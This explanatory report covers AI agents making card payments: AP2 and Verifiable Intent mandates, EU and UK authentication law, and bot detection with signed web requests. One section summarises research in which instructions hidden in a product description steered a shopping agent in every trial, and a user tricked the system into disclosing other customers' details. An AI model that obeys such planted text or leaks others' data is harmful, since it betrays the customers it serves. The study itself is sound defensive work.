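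EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications behind chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would let merchants, issuers and networks find out what the customer authorised, information they don't routinely exchange today. In September, FIDO's chief executive wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had no reliable way to confirm who or what is behind an agent's transaction.

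There is little evidence yet that mandates are in everyday use. Google's code samples run against mock payment providers, and its documentation describes purchases made without the customer present as coming in "the near future". Demand may also be modest, since Mastercard found in a report on agent shopping that only one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase on its own.

### The Lisbon trip as a mandate

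AP2 defines two conditions for the basket and eight for the payment. Three of the payment conditions don't matter for the Lisbon trip, because two govern repeat purchases and the third restricts which companies may start a payment from a bank account. The remaining seven might look like this for a customer who asked for "a return flight to Lisbon, 8 to 12 May, at most $500". The agent would have to propose the four airlines and the payment deadline, because the customer mentioned neither.

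| Condition in the open mandates | What it might contain | The $480 basket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount range | At most $500 | $480 | Pass |
| Allowed payees | Four airlines | One of the four | Pass |
| Allowed payment instruments | The customer's credit card | The same card | Pass |
| Execution date | Pay by 30 April | Paid before then | Pass |
| Reference | Only with this checkout mandate | Hash matches | Pass |
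| Allowed merchants | The same four airlines | One of the four | Pass |
| Line items | One ticket from a list of product IDs | One ticket on the list | Pass |

No row covers the travel dates, since the execution date limits only when the payment happens. The agent could record "8 to 12 May" only through the list of product IDs, so it would have to work out in March which tickets fit and list their IDs.

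If it did, the airline could stop the wrong ticket. A ticket for 9 May would have a different ID, so the airline would have to refuse the order even though the price, card and agent were all acceptable. But the check works only if the airline gives tickets for different dates different IDs and keeps those IDs unchanged from March until the purchase. That is a fair assumption for a shoe in a given size, but an airline may create a new ID each time somebody searches for a fare, in which case no list drawn up in March would match.

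If the agent leaves out the list and relies on the other six conditions, the 9 May ticket passes again. An airline that is unsure whether it can meet a vague request may ask the customer to come back and confirm. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the agent can't complete the purchase overnight while the customer is asleep.

The list of IDs also catches unwanted extras. Suppose the airline adds a $15 seat reservation, bringing the total to $495. That is under the ceiling, so a check on price alone would approve the order. AP2 requires the basket to contain the listed items and nothing else, so the order fails. If the airline included the charge in the fare and kept the same ID, the order would pass.

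A faulty agent could still buy two tickets if two airlines cut their fares on the same night. Each basket meets the conditions, and neither airline knows about the other's sale. AP2 forbids the agent to use an open mandate for a second basket until it holds a signed rejection of the first, but the agent developer's own code has to enforce this. The wallet and the card network, which might see both payments, may refuse the second but don't have to.

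Now suppose the $480 ticket passes every test in the table, leaving on 8 May and returning on 12 May, but is non-refundable and has an eleven-hour overnight layover. Most people would reject it immediately. The order still goes through because the mandate doesn't mention refunds or layovers. Google's sample basket includes a return policy, so the airline's signed basket could easily state that the fare is non-refundable. The record would then show the restriction, but the mandate would have no condition to check it against.

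AP2 lets companies define new conditions, as long as they specify exactly how to evaluate them. A travel company could define one for refundable fares and another for the longest acceptable layover. But a merchant must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. This is safer than ignoring the condition, which might be the one that matters most, but it means a customer who insists on a refundable fare can buy only from airlines whose software supports that condition. Agent developers who want their customers' orders to succeed will be tempted to leave such conditions out.

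Some requests are hard to write as conditions. Google's documentation gives the example of a customer who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write down, but "close" depends on the venue and on which other seats are available. Similarly, most travellers might call a layover "sensible" if it is under four hours, but accept a six-hour one to save $200. People settle these trade-offs when they see the options, and a customer who signs the conditions in advance hasn't seen those options yet.

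According to an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, the conditions in Verifiable Intent cover the transaction but not whether circumstances have changed by the time the agent acts. If the customer was flying to Lisbon for a wedding and the couple called it off a week later, the mandate would remain valid and the agent would still buy the ticket.

### What the customer signed and what the customer meant

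A valid mandate proves that a particular key signed a set of terms and that the purchase falls within them, but cryptography can't show whether those terms match what the customer wanted. The customer states only part of what they want, and the agent turns that statement into conditions. The signature protects those conditions from later changes, but it doesn't correct anything the customer left out or the agent misunderstood before signing.

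The AP2 specification has the agent draft the mandates once it has worked out what the customer wants, but doesn't cover how to work that out, which is left to the agent's developer. Suppose the agent misreads the request and lists only tickets for 9 May. The customer glances at the screen, sees Lisbon and $500, and approves. The airline would then have to accept an order for the wrong ticket and refuse an order for the right one. If the customer complained, the airline could produce a mandate that appeared to show a request for 9 May.

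The trusted surface and the requirement to repeat the task back should catch some of these mistakes, but how many depends on what the customer sees and how carefully they read it. In Google's sample, for example, the product's title in the open mandate is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The size, a women's 9, appears only in the product ID, a long string of lower-case words joined by underscores. The merchant compares the ID and ignores the title, so a customer who read only the title would approve a size without seeing it. A well-designed screen could show the size clearly, but the specification gives the merchant no way to check that it did.

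Keeping the customer's original sentence alongside the conditions would help. Unlike Visa's instruction, AP2's mandates have no field for it, and AP2's designers consider the content of prompts sensitive information that they want to protect. A reviewer could therefore compare the ticket with the mandate, but would need the agent developer or the customer to produce the chat before comparing the mandate with the request.

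*When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents Verifiable Intent as a way to know that an agent is doing "exactly what we asked — and nothing more". Verifiable Intent is much better at showing that the agent did nothing more. An agent that spends too much or pays an unapproved merchant breaks the signed limits, and counterparties can detect this without understanding the request. Showing that the agent did exactly what the customer asked would require a faithful translation of the request, and Mastercard itself calls turning delegated intent into enforceable constraints "the decisive challenge".

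### Steering an agent inside a valid mandate

Somebody can also cause an agent's mistakes deliberately through prompt injection, which is placing instructions for the agent in material it reads, such as a product description. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this on a shopping system they built according to AP2. Four agents played the shopper's assistant, the merchant, the payment processor and the wallet, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The test used invented customer data, the arrangement in which the customer is present, and an earlier version of AP2 that had different names for the mandates. Every request was for basketball shoes for outdoor use.

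In ten trials without hidden instructions, the assistant never ranked an irrelevant product first, although one trial showed some instability. The researchers then hid instructions in one product's description, as a dishonest merchant might, and the assistant ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted something the shopper wanted, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so it is harder to tell how much the hidden instructions mattered. The signatures did not prevent the manipulation because it happened before anybody signed.

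Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true attack success rate as low as about 69%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also tried only one request on one model, wrote the attacks by hand and added no filters. Newer models may well resist better, so the result is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate of today's shopping agents. The test also measured which product came first in the list, and a shopper who saw the wrong brand in the basket could still have refused to sign.

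The Lisbon customer would be asleep and wouldn't have that chance. The harm an attacker could do would depend on how tightly the agent had drafted the mandate. If the mandate contained a full list of acceptable tickets, planted text could only push the agent from one acceptable ticket to another. If it set only a price ceiling, with no list of airlines, it would protect the customer from a fake travel site no better than the token's ceiling did. The agent could also come across planted text in March, while researching which tickets to list, and the customer would then be approving a list that the attacker had influenced.

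AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a possible attacker. AP2's designers argue that the conditions in the mandate keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded", even when the agent chooses badly. This is a reasonable claim about the money, as long as the conditions are tight and the counterparties check them. But the customer booking the Lisbon trip could still spend up to $500 on a useless ticket. The designers also point to the merchant's signature on the basket, which proves the offer is genuine but doesn't help if the merchant planted the prompt injection.

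Debi and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a malicious user tried to make the system reveal other customers' details. The system revealed them in two of ten trials and partly attempted to get the data in three more. In one failure, it accepted the user's claim to be somebody else and never checked it again. With so few trials, the true disclosure rate could be from about 3% to 56%.

This weakness is simpler to fix than steering, because a wallet, like a bank, doesn't need a language model to decide whose account to open. Version 0.2 of AP2 requires companies to do all validation with ordinary code, even if they use language models to communicate. Debi and colleagues similarly recommend that checks on data access run outside the model. No comparable check exists for whether a pair of shoes is what somebody wanted. For that problem, they suggest only filters that look for planted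 instructions before the agent reads them.

### Privacy

A more detailed mandate reveals more about the customer. The Lisbon mandate shows when the customer will be away from home, which airlines they would consider and how much they are prepared to pay. A mandate for medicines or legal advice could reveal much more. There is also a commercial risk, because an airline that knew about the $500 ceiling would have a reason to charge $499.

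The designers reply that no counterparty needs the whole record. The airline gets the checkout mandate, which contains no price ceiling. The wallet, the network and the processor get the payment mandate, which has the ceiling but only a hash of the basket. Selective disclosure hides the airlines that the customer didn't use, and the shared hash can be used to link the two mandates in a dispute. Fourez makes the same case for Verifiable Intent and writes that trust and privacy "are not tradeoffs".

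This is a good answer to the worry about curious merchants. An airline that processes its own payments might see the ceiling, but by then it has already signed a basket with a fixed price. The answer is less convincing about storage. According to Google's documentation, resolving disputes will require keeping the mandates together with the details the agent disclosed, but the specification leaves others to decide how long to keep them and who may retrieve them. It also allows companies to share mandates more widely under separate agreements. Six banks have called for an audit trail of agents' purchases, which would require someone to keep such records. The agent developer, meanwhile, ordinarily has the customer's entire conversation.

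Hiding the basket also keeps the issuer from noticing an odd ticket, a tradeoff Fourez doesn't discuss. Under AP2, the issuer may receive the payment mandate, which would confirm that the price and airline were within the customer's limits. But the departure date is in the basket, and the issuer has only the basket's hash.

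## Meeting strong customer authentication rules

A signed mandate is useful evidence of what the customer allowed, but the law in Europe and the UK also requires the customer's bank to authenticate the customer, normally for every online payment. This rule, strong customer authentication (SCA), comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which the UK kept in its own law after Brexit. The EU has agreed on a successor, the Payment Services Regulation, but PSD2 will probably apply until around the end of 2028. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the EU has no special rules for agents, so SCA, which was written for people, also applies when an agent books the Lisbon flight.

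### One code for one amount and one payee

Article 97 of PSD2 requires strong customer authentication (SCA) when a payer accesses their payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. According to Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026), the bank must check two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a face or fingerprint.

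The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the two factors must also be independent, so that a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get the other. An agent that holds the customer's banking password and can read their text messages breaks that separation, because anyone who takes over the agent gets both.

Online payments must also meet a requirement called dynamic linking. The check must produce an authentication code specific to the amount and the payee, as Chambers' *EBA Q&A clarifies strong customer authentication requirements in open banking solutions* explains. If either changes afterwards, the code stops working, so a criminal who intercepts the approval for a $480 airline ticket can't use it to send $480 to another payee.

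Suppose an EU bank issued the Lisbon customer's card and the airline's acquirer is also in the EU. In March the customer can use a fingerprint to sign a mandate covering any price up to $500 at any of four airlines. Eleven days later, the bank needs an authentication code specific to the $480 price and the chosen airline. The agent has only just found that fare, and the customer is asleep and can't approve it.

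The unknown price is easier to handle than the unknown seller, because the law provides only for an unknown price. Hotels and car rental firms often don't know the final bill when a customer hands over a card, so the law lets the bank block an amount the customer has agreed to and release the difference later. A customer could in theory agree to a $500 block, though it would tie up that much credit until the agent found a fare.

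Consent is less of an obstacle than authentication. Taylor Wessing thinks a bank's contract can generally let a customer consent to a series of payments in advance. The instruction in March may therefore count as permission for the flight, but the bank would still have to authenticate the payment or find a lawful reason not to.

### Asking the customer at checkout

The legally safest option is to ask the customer to approve the purchase. When the agent finds the fare, the bank or wallet shows the customer the airline's name and the $480 price, and the customer confirms with a fingerprint, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. The law firm Ashurst says SCA is necessary when an agent initiates a payment for a payer, and this arrangement provides it.

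The drawback is that the customer has to be awake to respond. Decoupled authentication, a feature of the 3-D Secure protocol, helps a little by letting the issuer contact the customer outside the checkout and wait hours or even days for an answer. But the airline would have to hold the seat in the meantime, and it has little reason to hold a discounted fare for someone it doesn't know.

Asking the customer to approve the payment also gives them only limited protection, because SCA covers the amount and the payee but not the details of the purchase. A bank's screen showing "$480" and the airline's name would look the same if the agent had chosen the ticket for the wrong date, 9 May. The customer would notice the mistake only if the agent or wallet also showed the itinerary, which the authentication rules don't require. Freshfields (2026) lists other questions that payment providers have to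 answer for themselves, including two that checking the customer's fingerprint doesn't answer: how to verify that an agent is legitimate, and whether they can ensure that a payment follows the payer's instructions.

### Treating the purchase as merchant-initiated

Merchant-initiated payments, such as a gym's monthly fee, don't need SCA each time. Some advisers would like to treat agents' purchases the same way. *Agentic checkout beyond the hype*, by the consultancy Reply, suggests using merchant-initiated payments with explicit consent that is limited to the agent. The customer would authenticate once, in advance, and wouldn't need to be present for the purchase.

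Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that this doesn't work. (MIT is the industry's abbreviation for a merchant-initiated transaction.) Berryman, a practitioner in payment authentication, tests the idea against the text of the new Payment Services Regulation and finds several problems:

- The customer triggers the payment by telling the agent to buy something, so the merchant has not initiated it.
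- The customer must give the mandate to the payee, under an agreement between the two of them. An agent's mandate usually goes to the agent.
- The exemption covers only payments made "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".

Under Google's AP2, the agent passes the customer's signed checkout mandate to the airline, and that mandate can name the airline as an approved seller. A lawyer could answer the objection about who receives the mandate by describing this as permission from the customer to the airline, delivered late. But the agent still places the order on the customer's behalf, so the other two objections stand, and I expect a cautious bank to side with Berryman. PSD2 doesn't define a merchant-initiated transaction, which leaves more room for argument until the new law applies.

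3-D Secure lets a merchant send a request without the cardholder present and label it "Other payment". Berryman points out that this label only records what the merchant says the payment is. The label therefore doesn't establish whether the payment meets strong customer authentication rules.

On Berryman's reading, a customer can still give a standing mandate to the merchant itself. For the Lisbon trip, the customer could authenticate with each of the four airlines in March and allow each one to charge up to $500 if it had a suitable fare. The airlines would then watch their own prices and start the payment themselves. This might satisfy the law, but it takes four sign-ups, it gives the agent nothing to do, and two airlines could each sell the customer a ticket. A standing mandate makes more sense for a supermarket that restocks the same household every week. Ashurst says setting up such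 a mandate also requires SCA, so the agent couldn't do it alone.

### The exemptions

Technical standards under PSD2 let payment providers skip SCA for some payments that the payer does initiate. KnowledgeLib's *PSD2 and EU Open Banking*, an online summary of the rules, lists them with their thresholds. Four matter most for shopping agents:

| Exemption | Main condition | The $480 flight |
|---|---|---|
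| Low value | Under €30 | Too expensive |
| Trusted payee | The customer has put the payee on a list at their bank | Only if the customer listed the airline beforehand |
| Recurring payment | The same amount to the same payee | A single purchase |
| Low-risk transaction | Up to €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate | Possible, in the strictest band |

The low-value exemption would suit an agent that buys a news article or a small data file. However, the bank must authenticate the customer again after five such payments in a row or a total of €100, depending on which limit it applies.

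Trusted payees look more promising for the overnight flight. If the customer's bank offers a trusted-payee list for card payments, the customer could authenticate once in March to add all four airlines. The bank could then let the $480 payment through without waking the customer. However, the exemption has no price limit and covers every payment from that customer to those airlines, so a thief with the card number might buy a $3,000 ticket there without being challenged. AP2's mandate is much safer because it limits the price, the seller and the period, but the current exemptions don't cover it.

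The ceiling for exempting low-risk transactions depends on the provider's fraud rate, which is the fraudulent share of its online card payments by value. A provider can exempt payments of up to €100 if its rate is at or below 0.13%, up to €250 at or below 0.06%, and up to €500 at or below 0.01%. At recent exchange rates, the Lisbon fare is between €250 and €500, so the provider would need a rate of 0.01% or less, which is at most €1 of fraud in every €10,000 of payments.

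The provider must keep its overall fraud rate low and also check the individual payment. The standards require it to look for abnormal spending, an unusual device or location, and known patterns of fraud. A purchase made in the middle of the night, from an IP address in a data centre, at an airline the customer has never used, could easily fail this check. An agent token would help by showing the issuer that a registered agent was paying, which would be an innocent explanation for the data centre address.

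This exemption is probably the most realistic way to complete the overnight purchase under today's rules, but nobody can promise the customer that it will apply. According to KnowledgeLib, the issuer makes the final decision on exemptions. The agent would learn only after submitting the payment whether the customer had to wake up and authenticate.

PSD2's standards also exempt certain secure corporate payment processes from strong customer authentication, if regulators are satisfied that they are equally safe. Consumers can't use these processes, so it may be easier for a company to have an agent buy web hosting or office supplies than for a family to have one book a holiday.

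### Letting a wallet or platform do the check

A bank can perform SCA in its own app or rely on another company, such as a digital wallet or shopping platform, to check the customer's fingerprint and report the result. Passkeys that customers create when they enrol a card make the second option fairly convenient. It also lets the customer see the basket and approve the payment on one screen, which makes a mistake such as a wrong departure date easier to spot than in a separate message from the bank.

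The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text of the new Regulation, requires the payer's provider to have an outsourcing agreement with any technical company that provides and verifies the authentication factors. A new agent developer would struggle to negotiate separately with hundreds of banks, so it will probably depend on a card network or a large wallet. The recitals would also make technical companies liable for failing to support SCA, but only for direct losses and only up to the amount of the payment, which is $480 for the Lisbon ticket.

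Delegating authentication doesn't help while the customer is asleep, because it changes who checks the authentication factors but doesn't remove the requirement to check them. A more ambitious argument is based on Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, in which the customer signs the conditions and the agent later signs the exact amount and payee. Together, the two signatures seem to provide everything the law requires, which is proof of the customer's identity and a code for one specific transaction.

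Different parties produce the authentication and the link to a specific amount and payee, eleven days apart, but the compromise text requires the authentication's own elements to make that link. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes the technical standards for EU payments, allows some reuse. According to Chambers, a customer who has just logged in to their bank can reuse one of the factors for a payment, but only within the same session and only if dynamic linking still holds. A bank that accepted a fingerprint from March would go far beyond that. The regulator could allow it one day, but I can find nothing in the present rules that does.

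### What the new Regulation changes

The Council and the European Parliament announced a political agreement on the Payment Services Regulation on 27 November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of the EU and European Parliament reach provisional agreement* (2025). The compromise text followed in April 2026. Parliament's economic committee approved it on 5 May by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council adopted its formal position on 29 October by 27 votes to none. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that, at the start of November, Parliament still had to hold its second reading and the regulation still had to be signed and published.

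The Regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) estimated a start in the first half of 2028, assuming publication by early summer 2026. If the EU publishes the Regulation in early 2027, most of the rules will apply from around the end of 2028.

The authentication articles don't mention AI agents. They keep SCA for payments the payer orders and dynamic linking for remote ones, so buying the overnight flight will be no easier than before. Several changes will still affect agents.

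Under the new text, a customer who orders a tokenised payment instrument remotely, or raises its spending limit, will have to pass strong customer authentication (SCA) unless an exemption applies. That wording seems to cover agent tokens. An issuer in Visa's scheme can currently accept a new pairing of card and device without challenging the customer, and the new rule would make that harder to justify. Being strict at enrolment is sensible because later purchases rely so much on that first check.

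The Regulation lets banks use two factors of the same kind if both are biometric, such as a face and a fingerprint, and the bank can show that they are independent. It also exempts some repeated bank transfers whose amounts vary. An agent could help a customer set up payments for an electricity bill this way. The customer must authenticate the arrangement and have an agreement with the company receiving the money, so a payment to an airline the customer has never dealt with wouldn't qualify.

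The provision on future exemptions may be the most important one for agents. Under it, the EBA must draft exemptions based on the level of fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. These exemptions can cover dynamic linking as well as SCA in general, so the EBA could propose one for small purchases under a signed mandate without any change to the Regulation. Its draft is due a year after the Regulation enters into force.

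### Where regulators stand

The EBA does not appear to have taken a public position on payments by AI agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that the EBA published a factsheet on the EU's AI Act in November 2025 and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The factsheet covers AI in banking and payments generally, so it offers little guidance on whether an agent can satisfy SCA.

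Britain is moving faster, at least in its published plans. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, said it would consider whether agent payments need new or different regulation (Payment Expert's *FCA 2026 payments regulatory priorities report* (2026)). The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, sets out the government's commitment to start revoking the SCA regulations so that the FCA can write "outcomes-based" rules, which set a goal such as low fraud and give firms more choice about how to reach it. The consultation also asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents. It closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*.

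The government asked questions about agents but did not propose legal wording, so British banks can't yet rely on a mandate in place of strong customer authentication. The FCA could eventually let them do so without waiting for the EU.

India's rules for recurring card payments show what a compromise might look like. The Reserve Bank of India generally requires a second factor for online card payments. As of 2025, however, a customer could authenticate once to register a mandate for recurring payments to a merchant and set a maximum amount. Later payments of up to ₹15,000 (about $170) then needed no second factor in most categories. The customer's bank had to notify them at least 24 hours before each payment, and they could opt out. The Lisbon fare would have been over the limit, and might have disappeared during the 24-hour wait. Still, the rules let customers authenticate in advance when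 the amount is small, the merchant is known and they have time to object.

### The Santander payment

On 2 March 2026, Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The agent bought a T-shirt in Spain (The Independent, *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent*, 2026). According to Santander (2026), the payment used Mastercard Agent Pay and ran through the bank's live payment systems, with limits and permissions set in advance. A company called PayOS coordinated the steps.

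Santander did not say how it authenticated the customer. The agent might have paid alone, since the bank referred to limits set in advance, but somebody could equally have approved the T-shirt with a fingerprint at checkout. The bank could also have used the exemption for low-value payments, since a T-shirt might well cost less than €30. The payment shows that a regulated European bank could process an agent's purchase in a "controlled environment", but it is not evidence that regulators have accepted an agent's mandate as SCA. Santander said the payment was not a commercial launch.

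Mastercard has since described another live European purchase, with ING and the payment processor Worldline. It lists authentication and strong consumer consent among the building blocks, but again doesn't explain what the customer had to do. Visa named passkeys as the authentication method in its European tests.

### Whether to relax the rule for agents

Pinsent Masons argues that SCA was designed for payments that people initiate and is "not well suited" to agents that make many transactions for a consumer. A customer who has to approve every purchase benefits much less from delegating. Someone who confirms ten small orders a day will probably also stop reading the requests. The UK government's consultation says an earlier review found that SCA's technical standards had reduced fraud but created burdensome friction for customers.

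The main evidence against exempting agents is that SCA has helped reduce fraud, which the EBA and the European Central Bank confirmed using data from 2022 to 2024, while warning that criminals were adapting (EBA's *E-mail alert* (2025)). The data predate the wide use of shopping agents, so they can't show how much fraud an exemption would cause. Still, supporters of an exemption have no comparable evidence for their position.

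Relaxing the rule would also make the first authentication much more valuable to a thief. Today, a criminal who tricks a customer into revealing one code can normally use it for only one payment. If a single approval covered a month of purchases, the criminal could use that code for all of them. An agent that chooses its own sellers could also send the money to a fake travel site, which is close to the kind of redirection that dynamic linking is meant to prevent.

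These objections are stronger against a general exemption for anything an agent buys than against a narrow one. Under a narrow exemption, the customer would pass SCA to sign a mandate with a low total spending limit, a short life and a list of named sellers, and the issuer would be able to see that an agent is paying. The Lisbon mandate, with its four airlines and $500 limit, could meet those conditions if the limit applied to all purchases combined. A thief who stole it could then buy at most $500 of flights, all from airlines the customer had chosen. The agent might still buy a ticket for 9 May while the customer is asleep, but SCA doesn't check flight dates even when the customer is there to authenticate the payment.

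## Telling a customer's agent from a hostile bot

The bank can authenticate the Lisbon purchase only if the agent reaches the airline's checkout. Online shops have spent years building filters against automated visitors, because many of the programs that reach a checkout belong to criminals or resellers. Some make small purchases to test stolen cards. Scalping software buys concert tickets or limited-edition trainers faster than people can, for resale at a higher price. An airline that wants agents' business has to keep these programs out while admitting an agent buying a single ticket for a sleeping customer.

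### What bot detection measures

A filter usually starts by checking the visitor's internet address. Home broadband and mobile addresses mostly belong to people, whereas a data-centre address suggests a program on a rented server. A customer's agent also has a data-centre address if its developer runs it in the cloud. Many criminals get around this check by paying to route their traffic through home connections, so a customer's agent can look more suspicious than a hostile bot.

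The shop's page also runs a script that collects details of the browser, such as its version, screen size, fonts, time zone and graphics hardware. Together these make up a browser fingerprint. Real customers use a wide mix of devices, so their fingerprints vary, but a criminal who starts a thousand copies of one virtual computer produces a thousand nearly identical fingerprints. An agent developer that gives every customer a fresh copy of the same cloud browser also produces nearly identical fingerprints.

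Other scripts record how the visitor moves the mouse and types. People move the pointer in uneven curves, pause to read, and correct typing mistakes. Software tends to click the exact centre of a button and fill in a whole field at once, whether it is working for a customer or a thief. A determined criminal can add fake wobbles and pauses, but an honest developer who did the same would be disguising the agent as a person.

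Speed ought to help tell them apart, because a card tester may try hundreds of card numbers in a few minutes, while a customer's agent has to read each page before choosing what to click. But one developer can serve millions of customers, so if Muse placed fifty orders with the airline in an hour, from one block of IP addresses and each with a different card, the traffic would look much like a card-testing attack. The Lisbon agent also resembled price-scraping software, because it checked fares for eleven days before buying.

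Visa's *From bot to buyer* confirms that agents' payments often match the patterns that older fraud systems are set to block. Visa gives no rate, and it promotes its own protocol as the remedy. Whether an agent looks like a hostile bot also depends heavily on where it runs. Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the customer's own computer, so it has a home IP address and an ordinary browser fingerprint, and only its movements and speed might give it away.

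Figures on bot traffic come mainly from companies that sell protection against it. Imperva, one of these companies, estimated in its 2025 *Bad Bot Report* that automated programs produced 51% of web traffic in 2024 and that malicious ones produced 37%. Those figures predate most of today's shopping agents. They also count traffic rather than orders, and one scraper can load thousands of pages without buying anything.

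Reliable figures on how often shops turn away legitimate agents are much harder to find. A shop that blocks a visitor rarely learns whether a customer or a criminal sent it, and Forter counts only the orders that agents managed to place.

### Signing each web request

Shops could avoid much of this guesswork if agents identified themselves in a way that others couldn't fake. The traditional method is the user-agent string, a line of text giving a browser's name and version, but any program can send any string. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains that two other methods also fall short, because lists of known internet addresses are confusing when agents run on rented cloud servers, and agreeing a secret password with every shop is impractical beyond a few partners.

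Their alternative, Web Bot Auth, applies digital signatures to web requests. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for shops and filters their bot traffic, and Major works at Google. The September 2026 version is a draft from a working group at the IETF, so details may still change. For the Lisbon flight, it would work like this:

1. The agent's developer creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed web address, normally on its own domain.
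2. When the agent requests a page from the airline, it signs a short text with the private key. The text contains the airline's domain name, the address of the developer's public keys, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. The airline's server, or the content delivery network in front of it, fetches the public key from that address. It can keep a copy for later requests.
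4. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature.
5. The server checks that the signature hasn't expired. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of no more than 24 hours. The airline can also ask for a nonce, a value meant to be used only once, and reject a request that repeats an old one.

The nonce is optional, and a basic signature covers the airline's domain but not the particular page. Without a nonce, somebody who copied a signed request, for example from a compromised server between the agent and the airline, could attach its signature to other requests to that airline until it expired. They could use a signature from a fare search to make a checkout request appear to come from the agent. Agents can prevent most of this reuse by signing the exact page address and a hash of the order form, but the draft requires neither. A fake travel site couldn't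 reuse a signature at the real airline, because the signature covers the domain of the site the agent was visiting.

If every check succeeds, the airline knows the request came from someone holding a key published at a particular web address. It can then log, limit or block requests linked to that address, much as it does with internet addresses today. Meunier and Major say a valid signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A criminal can register a domain, publish a key and send valid signatures, then move to another domain once shops notice. The system is for developers who want shops to recognise them from one visit to the next, and each shop decides whom to trust.

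### What Visa adds about the customer and the payment

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests, and the shop or its content delivery network checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. To pass this check, a criminal would therefore need to get past Visa's registration checks or steal an approved agent's key.

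Visa describes three kinds of information that the agent can send. The first indicates that a trusted agent wants to look up or buy a specific product. The second helps the shop recognise the customer, for instance as someone who already has an account there. The third is payment information in a form that suits the shop's checkout. Web Bot Auth covers none of this by itself, since its designers left out the identity of human users and any permission they have given.

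Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* describes two labels inside the protocol's signature, one for an agent that is only browsing and one for an agent that intends to pay. An airline could let a browsing agent look up fares and apply stricter checks only at checkout.

These labels could conflict with the latest Web Bot Auth draft, which requires a label of its own and lets shops discard signatures that lack it. If Visa still uses the labels Eco describes, a shop that follows the draft strictly might ignore a genuine Visa signature. An agent could avoid this by attaching two signatures, which the draft allows.

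According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, a valid signature shows the merchant that the agent is genuine and that the customer has allowed it to act. This is a much stronger claim than Meunier and Major make. But the agent signs with its developer's key, so the signature alone proves only that the claim of permission came from the developer's software. Stronger evidence of the customer's permission has to come from elsewhere, such as the passkey the customer used to approve an instruction or a mandate signed on the customer's phone.

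A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent understood the request or behaved well. An order for the 9 May ticket would have one, and so would an order a thief placed through a genuine agent.

Support for signed requests is growing among the companies that run bot filters. Digital Transactions reports that Visa is working with bot-management firms to help them recognise its approved agents, and that Cloudflare is working with Mastercard and American Express on a system based on Web Bot Auth. This may matter more than what individual shops do, because a small shop is unlikely to write its own signature checks but may well use a filter that includes them.

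### Ten thousand automated checkouts

A filter's accuracy can be misleading when most automated visitors are hostile. Suppose 10,000 automated checkouts reach a shop, of which 500 come from customers' agents and 9,500 from hostile bots. The shop's filter passes 95% of the customers' agents and only 2% of the hostile bots. Now suppose that checking signatures cuts the second rate to 0.1%. These numbers are invented for illustration:

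| | Reach the checkout | Pass the filter | Pass with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' agents | 500 | 475 | 475 |
| Hostile bots | 9,500 | 190 | About 10 |
| Hostile share of those let in | | 29% | 2% |

The first filter stops 98% of hostile bots, yet more than a quarter of the visitors it lets in are hostile. If each order is worth $218, Forter's average for agents, and the shop makes a 10% profit on genuine orders but loses the full value of fraudulent ones, the 475 genuine orders earn about $10,400 and the 190 hostile ones cost about $41,400. The shop would do better to block every agent. With signatures, the hostile orders cost only about $2,100, and letting agents in becomes profitable. The shop breaks even when about 0.5% of hostile bots get through. A real shop would lose less, because issuers would decline some of the stolen cards and scalpers generally pay for what they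 take.

The result also depends on customers' agents signing their requests. If only a fifth of them did and the shop turned the rest away, 95 genuine orders would get through instead of 475. Losses from the ten hostile orders would cancel the profit of about $2,100 on those 95. The 0.1% rate also might not last, because once forging an agent's identity became difficult, thieves would have more reason to sign up for a genuine agent and give it stolen cards.

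### Block, allow, limit or ask the customer

Blocking every agent makes most sense when automated buying does real harm and adds few sales. A shop releasing 500 pairs of popular trainers will sell them anyway, and even an honest agent gives its owner an advantage over people clicking by hand. An airline with empty seats, however, loses customers if it blocks every agent.

A shop can reasonably treat a recognised agent like any other customer when it knows the person behind the order and has little to lose. A supermarket that has delivered to the same address twenty times doesn't need to worry much if an agent places the next order.

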